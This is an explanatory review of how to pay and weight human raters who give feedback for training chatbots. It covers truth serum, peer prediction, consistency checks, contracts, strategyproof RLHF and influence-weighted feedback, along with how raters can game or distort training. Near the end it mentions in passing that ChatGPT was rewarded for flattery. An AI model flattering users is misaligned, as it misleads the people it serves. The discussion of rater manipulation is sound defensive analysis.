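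## Incentives for honest feedback

A trust score limits the damage a bad rater can do, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to rate more carefully. Employers can do that by paying more for good answers. This should help most with raters who are careless or in a hurry. A rater who wants to manipulate the model may not care about a bonus, so a defence against that person has to limit how much a false answer can affect the model.

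### Do bonuses improve answers?

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested financial and social incentives on workers analysing content in an online labour market. Most of the incentives had weak effects, but workers were more accurate when the researchers asked them to think about how other workers would respond and linked their pay to those responses. Mitra and colleagues later found that bonuses added little for workers who had already passed a screening test.

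One of Shaw and colleagues' schemes used the Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the highest payments go to answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The arithmetic is hard to follow, so researchers usually tell people only that honest answers will earn the most.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such schemes, argues that most experiments on the truth serum have therefore tested this announcement rather than the payment formula. The announcement can have a large effect. In two experiments, people said how much they would give away or how they would vote on a donation. Some made a real decision and others answered a hypothetical question, with or without the announcement.

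| Experiment | Real decision | Hypothetical | Hypothetical, with announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of earnings people gave away | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Share who voted to donate | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In the voting experiment, warning people that they might exaggerate their generosity worked as well as the announcement. In another study, the announcement and truth-serum payments did not change what people reported about their health, well-being and language knowledge.

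The announcement that honesty earns the most may also be untrue. It holds only if other people are honest too, and the review mentions a study in which honesty did not earn the most. Workers who compare experiences could discover this and stop believing the employer.

There is a little evidence that the formula works even when people aren't told that it rewards honesty. In one experiment, people who weren't told this but saw their score after each question claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on. None of these experiments asked people to compare chatbot responses.

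### Paying for agreement

When nobody knows the right answer, an employer can use peer prediction, which pays workers according to how well their answers match or predict those of other workers. The simplest version pays for every match, so workers can earn the maximum by all saying yes every time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by subtracting the agreement that would have occurred anyway. For yes-or-no questions, the simplest form of their rule has two steps:

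1. Take a question that both workers answered, and add 1 if they agree.
2. Take another question that only the first worker answered and one that only the second answered. Subtract 1 if those two answers match.

Suppose yes and no are equally common as correct answers, and two workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. On the shared question, they agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Their answers to the unrelated questions match 50% of the time. Each worker therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per question on average.

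| What the two workers do | Agree on shared question | Match on unrelated questions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| One answers carefully, one guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always say yes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One answers carefully, one reverses every answer | 32% | 50% | −0.18 |
| Both reverse every answer | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both copy the same AI model | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

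If the workers have accuracies p and q, and a share h of the correct answers is yes, the average reward is

2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1) × h × (1 − h)

Dasgupta and Ghosh's version for equally accurate workers leaves out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect their argument. A guesser has an accuracy of 0.5, which makes the product zero. More accurate workers earn more, so workers have a reason to make an effort as well as to tell the truth.

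The employer multiplies the reward by a sum of money large enough to cover the effort of answering carefully. If a careful answer takes effort that a worker values at five cents and a guess takes none, the multiplier has to be at least 28 cents in the example. If 90% of the correct answers are yes, the average reward falls to 0.065 and the multiplier has to be at least 77 cents. The scheme is therefore expensive for tasks such as looking for rare harmful content.

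Rewards can also be negative. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to each reward so that no worker owes money. With the 28-cent multiplier, a guesser would then earn 28 cents per question and a careful worker 33 cents, so most of the pay would not depend on effort.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else answers carefully and honestly, no worker gains by doing anything else, and that no other stable pattern of behaviour pays more. But as the table shows, a group that reverses every answer earns just as much as an honest one. As with Dawid-Skene, a few trustworthy people solve this problem. Careful honesty is essentially the only stable outcome if each question has even a small chance of going to someone who is certain to answer honestly and more accurately than random guessing. The employer doesn't need to know who these people are.

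### When workers copy the same model

The proofs assume that workers can't collude, since they don't know whom the employer will compare them with. But workers who copy from the same chatbot can coordinate their answers without any contact. Two people who do this always agree on the shared question, while their answers to unrelated questions match only half the time, so each earns 0.50, nearly three times as much as a careful worker.

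Copying can earn more than careful work even when most workers are honest. Suppose 30% of workers copy a model that is right 80% of the time, and the rest work carefully and are equally accurate. A copier earns 0.50 when the employer compares them with another copier and 0.18 otherwise, for an average of 0.28. A careful worker puts in more effort but earns 0.18 in either case.

Copying a worse model can still pay better than answering honestly if enough workers do it. If the model is right 60% of the time, a lone copier earns 0.06, less than an honest worker. Once more than about 21% of workers copy, copying pays better. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated a higher rate of AI use, 27.6%, when nobody discouraged it.

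*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) describes the general problem as one of "cheap signals", meaning information that is easy to obtain and agree on. Students who grade one another's essays could check only the grammar and still agree well. People may also knowingly give a wrong answer because they expect others to give it. In one of the paper's examples, workers who know the answer is Maine may say Florida. An AI model gives workers a cheap signal for almost any question.

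An employer would therefore need to prevent copying before paying for agreement. Otherwise the payments would encourage it.

### Peer prediction with real workers

In the best-known test, Gao and colleagues (2014) had Mechanical Turk workers play a simple peer prediction game over many rounds. Each worker privately received one of two signals, saw what each combination of reports would pay, and chose which signal to report. Workers soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth. The incentive made their reports less honest than those of a control group that received a fixed payment.

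The test put peer prediction at a disadvantage in several ways. Reporting the truth took no effort, which favoured fixed pay, and repeated rounds gave workers time to coordinate. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) adds that nobody had told the workers that honesty was also a stable strategy, though a real employer would have had reason to. The game also used an older payment rule, under which giving the same report every time could pay well. Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their rule to remove that reward.

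A 2020 study came closer to testing their rule by paying some Mechanical Turk workers for forecasts using a mixture of accuracy payments and Correlated Agreement, which extends Dasgupta and Ghosh's approach to more kinds of answer. But *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reports that every group's average forecast was worse than random guessing. The study also compared the workers with experienced forecasters who had earned money for accuracy, so the workers weren't really playing against one another. It therefore provides little evidence about whether the rule makes people more honest.

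### Paying people to agree with themselves

Liu and colleagues wanted a measure of effort that doesn't depend on another person's taste. In their model, a rater judges some share of the comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest, and the employer wants to know that share.

Expert review is a weak way of measuring how careful a rater is. On three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert had to review between 100 and 500 comparisons to tell a careful rater from a less careful one reasonably well. The fourth required far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. Even these figures are optimistic, since they hold only if the employer knows how the whole population would divide on every comparison. For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert might have to repeat several hundred of them. Liu and colleagues note that a company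 that could afford this could have the experts do the labelling.

Their alternative is to show raters some comparisons twice and count how often they make the same choice. If a rater treats a share η of the comparisons carefully, the probability of a match is

½ + ½ × c × η

Here c measures how consistent careful raters are. If they repeat their earlier choice 95% of the time, c is 0.9. A rater who guesses on one comparison in five would then repeat their choice 86% of the time, and one who always guesses would do so 50% of the time.

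The same formula describes agreement with an expert, but with a much smaller c. If opinion on each comparison is split 70 to 30, c is only 0.16, and the two raters agree with the expert 58% and 56.4% of the time. Telling the raters apart with a 5% chance of error either way would take more than 10,000 expert reviews, compared with about 110 repeated comparisons.

This advantage depends on careful raters having stable preferences. If they changed one choice in five, the repeats needed would rise to about 530. Ghafouri and colleagues found that 20% of repeated scores in PRISM differed substantially, which suggests that such instability is possible, although a changed score does not necessarily mean a changed choice. Liu and colleagues assumed in their main comparison of payment schemes that careful raters change only 1% of their choices, but they report that the overall pattern also held for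 other values.

Raters who always choose the longer response will pass every consistency check, as will consistent liars and many raters who copy from a chatbot. This matters more once consistency affects pay. Raters who don't know that questions will be repeated have no reason to prepare for them, but raters on a bonus contract have to be told what earns the bonus.

### A single bonus or a sliding scale

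Once an employer can measure quality, it has to decide how to base pay on that measure. Liu and colleagues compare a binary contract, which pays a fixed bonus to raters who reach a pass mark, with a linear contract, which adds the same amount for each matching choice.

Suppose a linear contract pays up to $100 a week, depending on the share of repeated choices that match. With c = 0.9, a guesser expects $50, a rater who is careful 80% of the time expects $86, and a fully careful rater expects $95. The employer can lower the base pay to recover the $50 that even a guesser expects, but going from 80% careful to fully careful still earns the rater only $9 more. If the rater wants more than $9 for the extra effort, the employer has to make pay rise faster with the share of matches.

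Liu and colleagues measure each contract against an ideal in which the employer sees the rater's quality directly. With n checked comparisons, the employer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to

- 1/√(I × n × log n) for the best binary contract
- 1/(I × n) for the best linear contract

where I is the amount of information that each check provides about quality. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its former size with a binary contract, and to 25% with a linear one. No contract of any kind can make the loss shrink faster than the linear rate.

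A careful rater may narrowly miss the pass mark through bad luck and lose the whole bonus, so raters who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that possibility. Under a linear contract, one unlucky mismatch reduces pay only slightly. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract would match the ideal with any number of checks.

The information term is c²/(1 − c²η²). For a rater who is careful 90% of the time (η = 0.9), this term is about 2.36 for a repeated comparison with c = 0.9 and 0.026 for an expert review with c = 0.16. One repeated comparison therefore provides about as much information as 90 expert reviews, so a good measure of quality can matter more than the form of the contract.

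These results describe what happens as the number of checks grows, and don't show which contract is better with 20 checks. An earlier study by Frick and colleagues (2023) found binary contracts optimal, but it assumed that workers choose from a few fixed levels of effort. Liu and colleagues let raters choose any level, which is more realistic. They used real preference datasets to set some of the numbers in their simulations, but didn't test either contract on paid raters.

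### Why exaggeration pays

Bonuses for effort don't help with a rater who works carefully but wants the model to behave a certain way. Such a rater may be well-meaning but have strong views and know that other raters disagree.

Suppose three raters score, on a scale from 0 to 10, how cautious a chatbot's food advice should be. Their honest answers are 2, 5 and 8, and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own answer. If the developer takes the average, the result is 5. The third rater can raise it to 5.7 by answering 10 instead of 8. The first rater then has a reason to answer 0, which brings the result back to 5 but leaves the developer with two false answers.

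If the developer takes the median, the result is 5 whether the third rater answers 8 or 10. That rater can change it only by answering below 5, which moves it further from what they want. Likewise, the first rater can change it only by answering above 5, and the second already has the result they want. Economists call a method strategyproof when, as here, nobody can gain by lying.

Raters can exaggerate in preference comparisons too, even though they only choose A or B. A rater who prefers the more cautious response in 70% of comparisons can choose it every time, and the reward model will learn a stronger preference than the rater has.

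*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how raters who misreport their preferences can distort training. It analyses methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. In one example, adapted here to chatbots, the first rater values only detail and the second only caution. Response style X scores ½ on both qualities, while style Y scores ¾ on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters are honest, X has a total value of 1 and Y has ¾, so the method chooses X. If the first rater pretends to dislike caution as much as the second likes it, their views on caution cancel out. X then appears to be worth ½ and Y still ¾, so the method chooses Y. The first rater's benefit rises from ½ to ¾, but the true total falls from 1 to ¾.

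Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a much worse case, in which one rater claims to care intensely about a quality that nobody values, and this invented preference outweighs the mild preferences of everyone else combined. The resulting model is almost worthless to the group. Ordinary RLHF, which doesn't estimate each rater's tastes separately, is also vulnerable to misreporting. It implicitly works like the Borda count, a voting system in which people can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

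### What a strategyproof method costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit.

The proof treats training as an election. According to a theorem from the 1970s by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, a strategyproof voting system with at least three possible winners must always follow one particular voter. A system that uses chance may sometimes choose between a fixed pair of options instead. Suppose 40 raters each have a different favourite style, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while everyone values a compromise at 0.99. The compromise has a total value of 39.6, but a system that follows one rater chooses that rater's favourite, which has a total value of 1.

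The median escapes this result in the food example because the raters' preferences have a simple structure, with each person wanting the result as close as possible to one point. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the idea to several qualities at once:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each quality from that rater's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across raters for each quality separately.
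3. Consider every set of medians that fits within the margins of error, and choose the model that does best under the least favourable set.

The method assumes that a rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the developer can adjust each quality without affecting the others. The second assumption is probably false for real chatbots. For example, adding detail to an answer usually makes it longer.

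Under these assumptions, the method is approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of comparisons per rater. It also depends on how well those comparisons cover the possible ways the model could behave. The loss compared with the best possible model is at most roughly

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants, logarithms and the effect of coverage. With 10 qualities and 40 raters, the first term is 0.5. To bring the second term down to the same size, each rater would have to make 64,000 comparisons. Hiring more raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. Even if all the raters want exactly the same thing, the factor of k remains in the bound.

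The median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose six of ten raters slightly like emojis (a value of 1) and the other four hate them (−4). The median is 1, so the model uses emojis, although their total value to the group is −10. As the group grows, the first term in the bound shrinks only if the median and the average converge, which doesn't happen when tastes are lopsided like this. Switching to the average would account for strong dislike, but it would again give raters a reason to fake it.

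### Rewarding accurate predictions with influence

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward. In each round, raters state the probability that response A is better than response B, and the developer trains the model on a weighted average of their answers. Later, the developer learns from customers which response was actually better, and updates each rater's weight:

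new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they preferred B. The constant α controls how quickly weights fall.

Exaggeration now reduces a rater's influence. Suppose a rater correctly believes that A will win 70% of the time. Reporting 0.7 gives an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.3. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12, so a rater who reports 0.7 each round would end with about three times the weight of one who reports 1.

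Hao and Duan prove that honest feedback maximises a rater's total weight over time. They also prove that the method's extra error compared with the single most accurate rater grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so the average extra error per round approaches zero. A simple average of the raters' feedback does not achieve this. In their simulations, the weights came to reflect raters' accuracy and the average extra error fell as expected, but Hao and Duan generated both the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random.

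Hao and Duan also claim that the median is not truthful in their setting. Their result differs from the food example because they assume each rater wants the developer to select their own report, so all the raters converge on the same arbitrary number. Raters in the food example want a result close to their honest answer and don't care whose report produces it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the model's final behaviour, which is closer to the threat of deliberate manipulation. Under Hao and Duan's method, as with trust scores, a rater with that motive could build up weight by rating honestly and then use it to lie on one topic. The method also treats customers' choices as the standard of truth. If customers reward flattery, as ChatGPT's users sometimes did, raters who predict this will gain influence and raters who object to the flattery will lose it.
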